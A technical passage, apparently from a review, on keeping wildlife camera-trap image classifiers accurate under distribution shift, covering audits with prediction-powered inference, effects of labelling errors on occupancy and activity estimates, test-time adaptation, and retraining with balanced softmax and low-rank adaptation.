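6. Calculate the 95% margin of error, ±1.96 × √( v_label/N + v_error/n ), where v_label is the variance of the classifier's labels (1 for B, 0 otherwise) and v_error is the variance of the errors from step 3.

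In the example with cloudy water, the classifier labels 10.5% of 10,000 images as B. In a typical audit of 200 images, it would miss eight images of B and wrongly label nine others as B. Correcting for these errors changes the estimate by (8 − 9)/200 = −0.5 percentage points, to 10.0%, which is correct. The adjusted count failed here because it relied on error rates from the old test set. Prediction-powered inference uses errors measured on the new images, so it needs no assumption about the kind of shift, but the operator needs new labels for every period.

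How much the method improves on the audit alone depends on the classifier. The next table assumes a true share of 10% and 200 audited images out of 10,000. The audit alone would then have a margin of error of ±4.2 percentage points.

| TPR | FPR | Share labelled B | Margin with prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 10.4% | ±1.7 points |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 13.5% | ±3.3 points |
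| 0.60 | 0.05 | 10.5% | ±4.1 points |

With the best of these classifiers, 200 labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,100 labels would on their own. With the classifier affected by cloudy water, the estimate is still correct on average, but it is hardly more precise than one from the 200 labels alone, because the classifier's errors vary almost as much as the true labels do.

For rare classes, the basic method can give a wider margin of error than the audit alone. If B appears in 1% of the images and the classifier has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.05, the margin is ±3.2 points with the basic method and ±1.4 with the audit alone. A later version avoids this by multiplying the classifier's labels by a factor λ in steps 1 and 3. Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the audit. The operator chooses the value that gives the smallest margin.

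### From wrong labels to wrong ecology

Ecologists use the labels to estimate other quantities, and rarely publish the labels themselves. These quantities include species richness (the number of species recorded at a site), occupancy (the probability that a species uses a site during the survey) and activity patterns (the hours at which a species is active). Some are much more sensitive to labelling errors than others.

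Occupancy models account for missed animals. Each camera's record is divided into survey periods. The model looks at sites where the species was recorded at least once, and uses the periods without a detection to estimate how often it is missed. If a classifier recognises 70% of visits and an animal comes past five times, the chance that the classifier will miss all five is only 0.2%. But standard models treat every detection as real. If the classifier has a 1% chance per day of reporting a species that is not there, about 26% of empty sites would have at least one false report within 30 days and count as occupied.

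#### Results from Kenya and Nepal

Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024; journal version January 2026) studied these effects in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*. They used images from 176 cameras in the Maasai Mara in Kenya and 148 in and around Bardia National Park in Nepal. They trained networks on some of the images, used the networks to label the rest, and discarded labels with confidence below 70%. They calculated the three quantities separately from the networks' labels and from expert labels. To see how much classifier error matters, they also trained networks on sets in which 1% to 50% of the labels were wrong, and on sets cut to as little as 1% of their original size.

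Species richness was the most robust measure, staying close to the expert result with up to 10% wrong training labels or with half the training images. With more wrong labels, the networks became less confident, so more of their predicted labels fell below the confidence threshold and rare species disappeared from the results. The choice of network made little difference.

Occupancy estimates were less reliable for individual species. In Kenya, experts found that elephants and zebras are more common further from human settlements and other infrastructure. All the networks reproduced this finding, even with 10% wrong labels, but they did not reproduce the same finding for eland. For Grant's gazelle, several networks produced an effect that was absent from the expert data, probably because they confused it with Thomson's gazelle, which had ten times as many training images. In Nepal, experts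 found that the nilgai, a large antelope, was more common outside the protected area, but none of the networks reproduced this.

The results for sambar deer in Nepal show why a classifier should not be judged by whether it gives the expected ecological result. The standard network missed the effect that experts had found, while some networks trained on much worse data reproduced it. Bevan and colleagues found that these networks did so only by coincidence, because they had mislabelled other species as sambar.

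The overlap between the networks' activity patterns and the expert patterns was mostly 0.8 to 1, where 1 means identical curves. The activity patterns depended more closely on the classifier's accuracy than occupancy did, because every detection contributes to the curve. Poorer training data mainly led to overestimates of daytime activity.

The networks' errors would probably be larger at new sites, with an automatic detector and very rare species, than in these results. Here, the training and test images came from the same cameras, the researchers trained on crops from hand-drawn boxes, and they left out species with fewer than 20 expert labels in the test set.

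#### SpeciesNet without human review

A 2026 study by Thornton and colleagues in the Journal of Applied Ecology tested whether projects could do without human review entirely. Washington State Magazine's *Quick, Spot the Animals* (2026) describes the work, by researchers at Washington State University and Google. They automatically labelled images from Washington state, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala with SpeciesNet, fitted occupancy models to the labels, and compared them with models based on expert labels. The two sets of models agreed in roughly 85–90% of cases, both on where animals occur and on which environmental factors affect them. Elevation is one such factor (The Applied Ecologist, *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models*, 2026).

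Processing took days instead of the usual six to seven months, which may justify some loss of accuracy for a programme that would otherwise publish its results a year late. But the remaining 10–15% of cases still matter, especially because the differences mainly concerned rare or hard-to-identify species, which conservation programmes often most want to follow. One of the study's authors helped to create SpeciesNet, so an independent test in other regions would be valuable.

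The study supports an earlier finding in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data* (Whytock et al., 2021) that automatic labels for images from Central African forests could be equivalent to expert labels for estimating species richness, activity and occupancy. However, Whytock and colleagues tested activity and occupancy on only four species.

#### When occupancy goes badly wrong

Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, reached a less favourable conclusion using 35 cameras in Doñana National Park in Spain. They compared expert labels with labels from online volunteers, an EfficientNet network they had trained, and the DeepFaune network, which other researchers had developed. The table shows the median occupancy across the park.

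| Labels from | Deer | Badger | Rabbits and hares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 98% | 76% | 24% |
| Volunteers | 100% | 83% | 17% |
| EfficientNet | 98% | 54% | 55% |
| DeepFaune | 98% | 69% | 76% |

Both networks gave the same occupancy as the experts for deer, which live almost everywhere in the park, but two to three times the experts' figure for rabbits and hares. False reports explain this pattern, because they can easily add sites for a scarce species but can hardly raise the occupancy of one that is already everywhere. In a simulation, Santoro and colleagues varied precision and recall between 50% and 100%. Precision, which false reports lower, affected the error in occupancy more than 20 times as strongly as recall did. When precision was low, making the animals easier to detect increased the error, because false reports then spread over more sites.

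The confidence threshold may explain part of the difference from the other studies. Santoro and colleagues set DeepFaune's threshold to 0.25, the lowest value it allows, while Bevan and colleagues required 0.70. A low threshold keeps more doubtful labels and so produces more false reports. *Improving the integration of artificial intelligence* lists the unclear use of confidence scores as one reason ecologists still lack a standard way to draw ecological conclusions from classifier output. The arithmetic above suggests that a high threshold is better for estimating occupancy, since the model can correct for missed animals but not for false reports. But too high a threshold removes rare species altogether, so the best value may differ between species.

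Ecologists can also use occupancy models that allow for false detections, or check the doubtful detections by hand. They often don't have to check them all, because an occupancy model uses only whether the species was recorded at each camera in each survey period. With 35 cameras and three periods, an expert needs at most 105 confirmed images per species, and can move on to the next camera or period as soon as one image is confirmed. The only errors left are then missed animals, which the model can account for. Activity patterns need more checking, because a classifier that misses more animals at night than by day will make a nocturnal species look less nocturnal, even if every remaining label is correct.

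## Keeping the classifier accurate: training, adaptation and updates

An audit can show that a classifier has become less accurate, but the operator still has to correct the problem. Some remedies can only be applied before the camera is installed. Others need unlabelled images from the site, and retraining needs labelled ones.

### Before the camera goes into the field

Varied training images and combined networks are safe choices. In the Borneo survey, training on more habitats raised accuracy at new cameras without extra images. In the Swiss lake, combining three networks gave the largest single gain in accuracy.

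Altering training images helps mainly against the changes the alterations imitate. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) compared methods on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. A network trained on images with adversarial noise had an average error of 50.2%. An ordinary network that adapted itself during use, by a method explained below, had an average error of 44.0% and did worse than the specially trained network only on noise.

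Giving a classifier a list of the species that occur at the site takes almost no effort and can improve accuracy more than further training. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* reports tests of BioCLIP 2 at ten camera traps. Its zero-shot balanced accuracy was 37.8% when it could choose among 1,096 classes, and 82.5% when it could choose only among the species known at each trap. A version retrained on labelled images from the trap, but without the list, reached 76.7%. However, the list has to include every species at the site.

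A larger network helps keep a classifier accurate when its inputs change, but doesn't remove the need for training on local images. In *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation*, Rastikerdar and Guan (2024) tested five EfficientNet networks of increasing size on camera-trap images from new places and later dates. The larger networks lost less accuracy, but all five improved with further training on local images.

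### Adapting with unlabelled images

Test-time adaptation changes a network during use, without labels or access to the training images. The two basic methods work on the batch-normalisation layers found in networks such as ResNet. For each feature f, such a layer calculates

output = γ × (f − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the feature's average and variance, γ and β are constants learned in training, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Normally, μ and σ² come from the training images.

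**Batch-statistics updating** calculates them from the incoming batch instead. For B images with L positions each,

μ̂ = (1/BL) Σ f  and  σ̂² = (1/BL) Σ (f − μ̂)²

Like subtracting a site's average features, this removes the effect of a refocused lens on the moths' wing spots.

**Entropy minimisation**, the method that Wang and colleagues call Tent, also makes the network more confident. The entropy of an image's class probabilities is

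H = −Σ p_c log p_c

It is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. For each batch, Tent takes four steps:

1. Calculate μ̂ and σ̂² in every normalisation layer.
2. Classify the images and average their entropies.
3. Change γ and β slightly to lower this average: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β, where η is the step size.
4. Use the changed network for the next batch.

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions are more often correct. This reasoning fails if most of the network's predictions are wrong to begin with. A network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of photographs of house numbers, and adapting it with Tent raised the error to 79.8%.

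#### When a batch holds only one species

Both methods need batches with a reasonable mix of classes, but a camera trap may photograph a single herd all afternoon. In the hardest setting of *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025), a batch contains only one to four of the candidate classes.

Subtracting the average caused errors when one moth species became more common, and a batch with only one species is the extreme case. If all the moths in a batch have large spots, μ̂ is the average of that species. Subtracting it centres these moths on the boundary between the two species, so the classifier mislabels half of them. A batch of only small-spotted moths would give the same distribution of outputs, so the feature no longer distinguishes the species at all.

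Entropy minimisation goes wrong in another way. Let z be the score for "deer" minus the score for "boar", p the resulting probability of "deer", and b a constant that the method can add to z for every image. The slope of the entropy is then

∂H/∂b = −z × p(1 − p)

A deer with z = 2 pushes b up with a force of 0.21, and a boar with z = −2 pushes it down equally hard, so the two cancel in a balanced batch. If every batch contains only deer, nothing pushes b down. With a step size of 0.1 and deer that start at z = 2, b passes 1 after 58 batches, and a boar that started at z = −1 is then labelled "deer". *STAG* (2024) describes how long runs of images from a few classes reinforce a network's errors in this way. According to *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), the network can easily end up giving every image the same label.

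In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured the loss of accuracy on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, first shuffled and then ordered so that images of the same class tended to follow one another. They also used images from a car's camera with artificial rain. The table shows the error rates.

| Method | CIFAR-10, shuffled | CIFAR-10, classes in runs | Car camera |
|---|---|---|---|
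| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% | 12.3% |
| Batch statistics | 21.6% | 73.4% | 35.4% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% | 39.6% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 10.9% |

The two basic methods halved the error on shuffled images but did much worse than no adaptation on the other streams, even though the images from the car were in their natural order. NOTE avoids most of the problem by learning from a memory of 64 images, balanced across the predicted classes. It also corrects an image's normalisation only if the image's own statistics differ clearly from those in training. But the network must contain NOTE's special layers from the start, so an operator can't simply add the method to an installed classifier.

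#### Gains on easy streams and collapse on long ones

With well-mixed batches, adaptation helps most where the fixed network is least accurate. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on CIFAR-10 photographs with 75 combinations of corruption type and strength. The methods raised average accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points. Tent raised it from 56.5% to 81.4% for the strongest corruptions, but only from 86.9% to 90.9% for the weakest. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 cases, mainly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the fixed network already classified at least 90% of the images correctly.

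Their networks did not collapse within 256 batches, but a monitoring camera runs for much longer. *RDumb* (2023) studies collapse on long streams and resets the network to its original weights at regular intervals. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the network when its outputs drift, which raised accuracy by another two to three points on streams of a million images. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after every reset and that no single interval is likely to suit every case.

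The evidence on test-time adaptation from monitoring images is discouraging. In *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024), the accuracy of methods that rely on normalisation statistics fell almost to the level of random guessing on satellite images when batches were very small. When class frequencies also changed, Tent and several other methods were still less accurate than the unadapted network at the largest batch size that fit in memory.

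Vision transformers such as BioCLIP 2 normalise each image separately, so batch statistics don't apply to them. Entropy minimisation is more stable on these networks, but *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) still found many failures in which the gradients suddenly exploded and accuracy then fell severely. An operator whose camera often records one species at a time therefore has little reason to let the classifier adapt without labels.

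### Retraining with labels at 546 camera traps

Labels solve the problem of learning from wrong guesses, but retraining can still make a classifier worse. The largest test of this is StreamTrap, the benchmark in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. It covers 546 camera traps from 17 public datasets, each with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months. For each trap, the researchers did the following:

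1. Divide the images into 30-day intervals, merging any interval of fewer than 200 images with its neighbours.
2. Retrain BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled training images from that trap up to the end of an interval.
3. Test it on images from the next interval.
4. Repeat for every interval and average the balanced accuracies.

The networks classified each animal from an image cropped around it, using a list of species known at the trap. The researchers left out species with fewer than ten images in an interval, and put equal numbers of images of each remaining species in the test sets.

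BioCLIP 2's zero-shot accuracy was above 90% at 161 traps but only 50–80% at another 162. The researchers chose 20 traps that covered the whole range of accuracy to find out whether retraining would help.

| Version of BioCLIP 2 | Average over 20 traps |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning on past intervals | 53.2% |
| Recommended recipe on past intervals | 82.2% |
| Recommended recipe on training images from all intervals | 90.4% |

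Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy at all 20 traps, including one where it fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. The last row is an upper limit, because a real project can't train on images that haven't been taken yet.

The researchers blame the small number of images of most species as well as changes over time. On average, the two most common species supply 71% of a trap's images (about 4,500), while the two rarest together supply about 49. Plain fine-tuning failed to beat zero-shot classification at 214 of the 546 traps, even with training images from all intervals. With the recommended recipe, this number fell to 72. At the six traps with the largest remaining losses, the training and test images differed strongly; for example, most of the training images showed daytime and the test images night.

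Balanced accuracy penalises a classifier that favours the common species, so a project that only needs the right labels for most of its images might lose less from plain fine-tuning than these figures indicate.

#### Measuring the change in species

To measure class-frequency shift at a trap, the researchers compare each interval with the next. If p_j(c) is the share of class c in interval j, and there are n intervals, then

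TCDS = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ_j Σ_c |p_j(c) − p_{j+1}(c)|

The abbreviation stands for temporal class distribution shift. Suppose a camera records three species over three months:

| Month | Deer | Boar | Hare | Sum of changes since the previous month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| June | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.30 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| July | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |

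The TCDS is the average of 0.60 and 0.20, which is 0.40. It ranges from 0, when the species mix stays constant, to 2, when the species change completely every month. Half the TCDS is the average share of images that would have to change species to turn one month's mix into the next, which here is 20%. Two traps the researchers use as examples have values of 0.12 and 0.77. Chance differences raise the value when a month has few separate events. The measure does not capture changes in appearance.

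#### Balanced softmax and low-rank adaptation

The recommended recipe combines two changes to the training. **Balanced softmax** keeps the common species from dominating. If η_c is the network's score for class c, n_c the number of training images of that class, and y the correct class, the loss is

loss = −log( n_y exp(η_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(η_c) )

Ordinary training uses the same formula without the counts. If a training set has 900 deer and 100 boar, and each species is equally likely to produce a certain blurred crop, nine out of ten such crops in training show deer. An ordinary network therefore learns to score deer higher by ln 9, or 2.2. With balanced softmax, the counts supply the factor of nine, so the network learns equal scores. It classifies new images without the counts, so it still scores the two species equally on such a crop. This suits balanced accuracy, but if deer are nine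 times as common next month, a classifier that scores deer higher makes fewer errors overall.

A class with no training images has a count of zero, so it drops out of the sum. Training therefore never directly lowers that class's score, whereas ordinary fine-tuning does.

**Low-rank adaptation** (LoRA) limits how much the network can change. It leaves each selected weight matrix W as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

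W′ = W + BA

When W is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, B is 1,024 × r and A is r × 1,024. The researchers used r = 8 in the attention layers, which relate the patches of an image to one another. With this setting, training adjusts 16,384 numbers for this matrix instead of 1,048,576. This makes the model less able to memorise a few images of a rare species, and should limit the distortion of pretrained features that ordinary fine-tuning can cause.

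The two changes worked only in combination. On 20 traps, with training images from all intervals, the researchers measured these averages:

| Training | Ordinary loss | Balanced softmax |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 86.0% | 90.3% |

A network whose weights are all trainable may be able to memorise the rare images whichever loss function is used, so the counts make little difference. The researchers did not test this explanation.

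With training on past intervals only, the recipe fell below zero-shot accuracy at five of the 20 traps in the main comparison, including four of the six traps with the highest zero-shot accuracy. It gained between 6 and 27 points at the eight traps where zero-shot accuracy was lowest. Retraining is therefore most worthwhile where the pretrained network does badly in a small audit.

Very rare species are another weak point. When the researchers added them to the tests at ten traps, zero-shot classification scored 73.1% and the recipe 73.4%. A version trained on images from all intervals scored only 66.8%. The researchers suspect this version had adapted too closely to the common species.

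#### Corrections after training

Two further corrections leave the training as it is. **Logit calibration** adds a constant γ to the score of every class that was rare or absent in the current interval:

label = the class c with the highest η_c + γ × 1[c ∈ A]

Here A is the set of these classes, and 1[c ∈ A] is 1 if c is in A and 0 otherwise. Suppose no hares appeared this month, and a new image scores 6.0 for deer and 5.0 for hare. With γ = 1.5, the score for hare rises to 6.5 and hare becomes the label. If the animal is a deer, the correction has caused an error, so the choice of γ affects accuracy.

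**Weight interpolation** mixes the pretrained weights θ with the retrained weights θ′:

θ(α) = αθ + (1 − α)θ′

If a weight was 0.40 before retraining and 0.60 after it, α = 0.25 gives 0.55. A larger α keeps more of the network's general knowledge but less of what it learned at the site.

The researchers also tried going back to an earlier version of the classifier, since next month may resemble last spring more than last month. The table shows results for 50 traps, all chosen from those where the recipe beats zero-shot classification when it can train on every interval.

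| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recipe on past intervals | 79.8% |
| With logit calibration | 83.7% |
| With weight interpolation | 83.2% |
| With the best current or earlier version | 86.1% |
| With the best of these three corrections at each trap | 86.7% |
| Recipe on training images from all intervals | 87.0% |

These gains are upper limits, because the researchers chose γ, α and the version by their accuracy on the test data. An operator, who doesn't have next month's labels, could instead train on everything except the latest labelled month, choose γ and α on that month, and use those values the following month. It is unknown how much of the gain would remain.

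### Deciding when to update

Every update requires new labels, so the researchers tested how long a classifier stays useful after updates stop. They used eight traps that had run for more than a year, stopped updating at different points, and tested each version on all later intervals.

| Share of intervals used for updates | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 73.1% | 77.8% | 82.7% | 84.9% |

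Retraining only for the first quarter of the intervals was worse than not retraining at all. The last quarter of the updates added only about two points. Each version was tested on different images, so some of these differences may reflect easier or harder months. *Continually Adapt or Not (CAN)*, an earlier study of the same 546 traps, also suggests that updates can become less frequent over time.

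At the end of each interval, an operator can either label the new images and retrain the classifier or keep the old version. The better choice is the one that gives higher accuracy in the next interval, whose images the operator has not yet seen. The researchers collected past cases from 80 traps, half in which updating was better and half in which keeping the old version was. The wrong choice lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. Where keeping the old version was better, it scored 86.2% and the updated one 65.3%. Where updating was better, the old version scored 64.6% and the updated one 89.6%.

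Two signals for deciding when to update the classifier need no new labels. One triggered an update when the classifier's average confidence fell below a threshold, and the other when the new images lay too far from the known classes in CLIP's feature space. In tests, the signals led to the right decision only 47–48% of the time. Following them gave accuracies of 75.9% and 76.4%, compared with 77.4% for deciding at random and 87.8% for always deciding correctly.

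Both signals probably failed because they describe the current month, while the benefit of an update depends on the next one. A large shift may also be temporary, or the month may have too few images of the new species to learn from. The test used only two simple rules, so better signals may exist, but the present evidence doesn't support updating a classifier automatically whenever a shift alarm goes off.

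### Updating on the camera itself

WildFiT, the system that Rastikerdar and Guan developed, avoids new labels by making its own training images. A camera trap sees few animals, but it can photograph the empty scene at any time. Before installation, the developers cut animals out of labelled training images and store them on the device. The device then works as follows:

1. Compare each new background with a recent one from about the same time of day. If a statistical test finds a difference, store the new background.
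2. After every 100 predictions, test whether the mix of predicted species has changed since the last update.
3. After either kind of change, paste stored animals onto recent backgrounds and test the classifier on these composites, whose labels are known.
4. Retrain only if accuracy on the composites has dropped.

The software makes composite images by placing each animal where it stood in its original picture, adding companions for herd animals, and putting nocturnal species in night scenes. Together, these rules raised accuracy from 82.9% with random placement to 86.9%. The software also adds 20 composites of every species to each training set so that the classifier can still recognize species that haven't appeared lately.

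The researchers tested a small EfficientNet network at new sites from three collections. Every version in the table started from the same network.

| Further training on | Serengeti, season 1 | Serengeti, season 4 | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local animals, labelled by the classifier | 55.4% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
| Local animals, with true labels | 66.0% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
| Composites, once | 79.8% | 74.7% | 66.0% |
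| Composites, with updates when needed | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

Training on the classifier's own labels did worst, since many of those labels were wrong after the move. Training on composites even worked better than training on true labels, because the local images contained few animals and an uneven mix of species, much as in StreamTrap. The comparison does not show that composites would beat a well-designed method that uses true labels, such as balanced softmax with low-rank adaptation.

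At one site, WildFiT updated the classifier seven times in 37 days, and each update took about three minutes on average on a small Jetson computer. It also ran the test on composites nearly 1,000 times, which together took about as much energy as five updates. The whole process used 11.2 watt-hours, which Rastikerdar and Guan equate with three AA batteries. That averages 13 milliwatts over the 37 days, so the computer would have to be off most of the time.

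WildFiT classifies whole scenes, including empty ones, so a change of background can greatly reduce its accuracy, and training on new backgrounds helps a lot. A system that crops the animals first would probably gain less. The stored animal images also never change, so if a species grows its winter coat or a new species arrives, the composites will not show it, and the test in step 3 may not detect the change.

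### A fixed classifier with audits, or constant updates

The best reason to update a classifier is that updating can make it more accurate. At the eight long-running traps, the continually updated classifier reached 84.9% accuracy. In the Serengeti season 4 images, WildFiT's later updates raised accuracy 14 points above what the single round of training at the start achieved. A fixed classifier also can't learn a species that arrives after training.

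Updates make counts from different years hard to compare. Suppose 10% of the images show boar in both years. The old version recognises 70% of them and wrongly reports boar in 5% of the other images, so it reports boar in 11.5% of all images. The new version recognises 90% and wrongly reports 1%, so its total is 9.9%. Boar seem to have declined by 14%, although only the software has changed. To avoid this, the operator has to keep the original images and run each new version on those from earlier years too. Retraining with low-rank adaptation also changes the network's representation of the images, so stored reference features and alarm thresholds no longer fit. Keeping a copy of the original network for shift tests avoids this.

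For long-term monitoring, keeping the classifier fixed between planned updates is usually better than updating it frequently. The operator can audit it every season and prepare an update when accuracy has dropped too far or a new species has arrived. At 80% accuracy, an audit of 200 images has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The operator can later train on the audited images, but can't then use them to measure the new version's accuracy. Frequent updates make more sense for alarms, where a missed animal matters more than a consistent time series, provided that someone checks each new version.

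Before deciding whether to switch to a new version, the operator can run it alongside the old one on the next month's images to see which is more accurate. An expert needs to label only the images that the two versions label differently. Suppose they give different labels to 120 of 1,000 randomly chosen events. The new version is right on 70 of these, the old one is right on 35, and neither is right on 15. The new version is then more accurate by 3.5 points, with a margin of error of 2.0 points.
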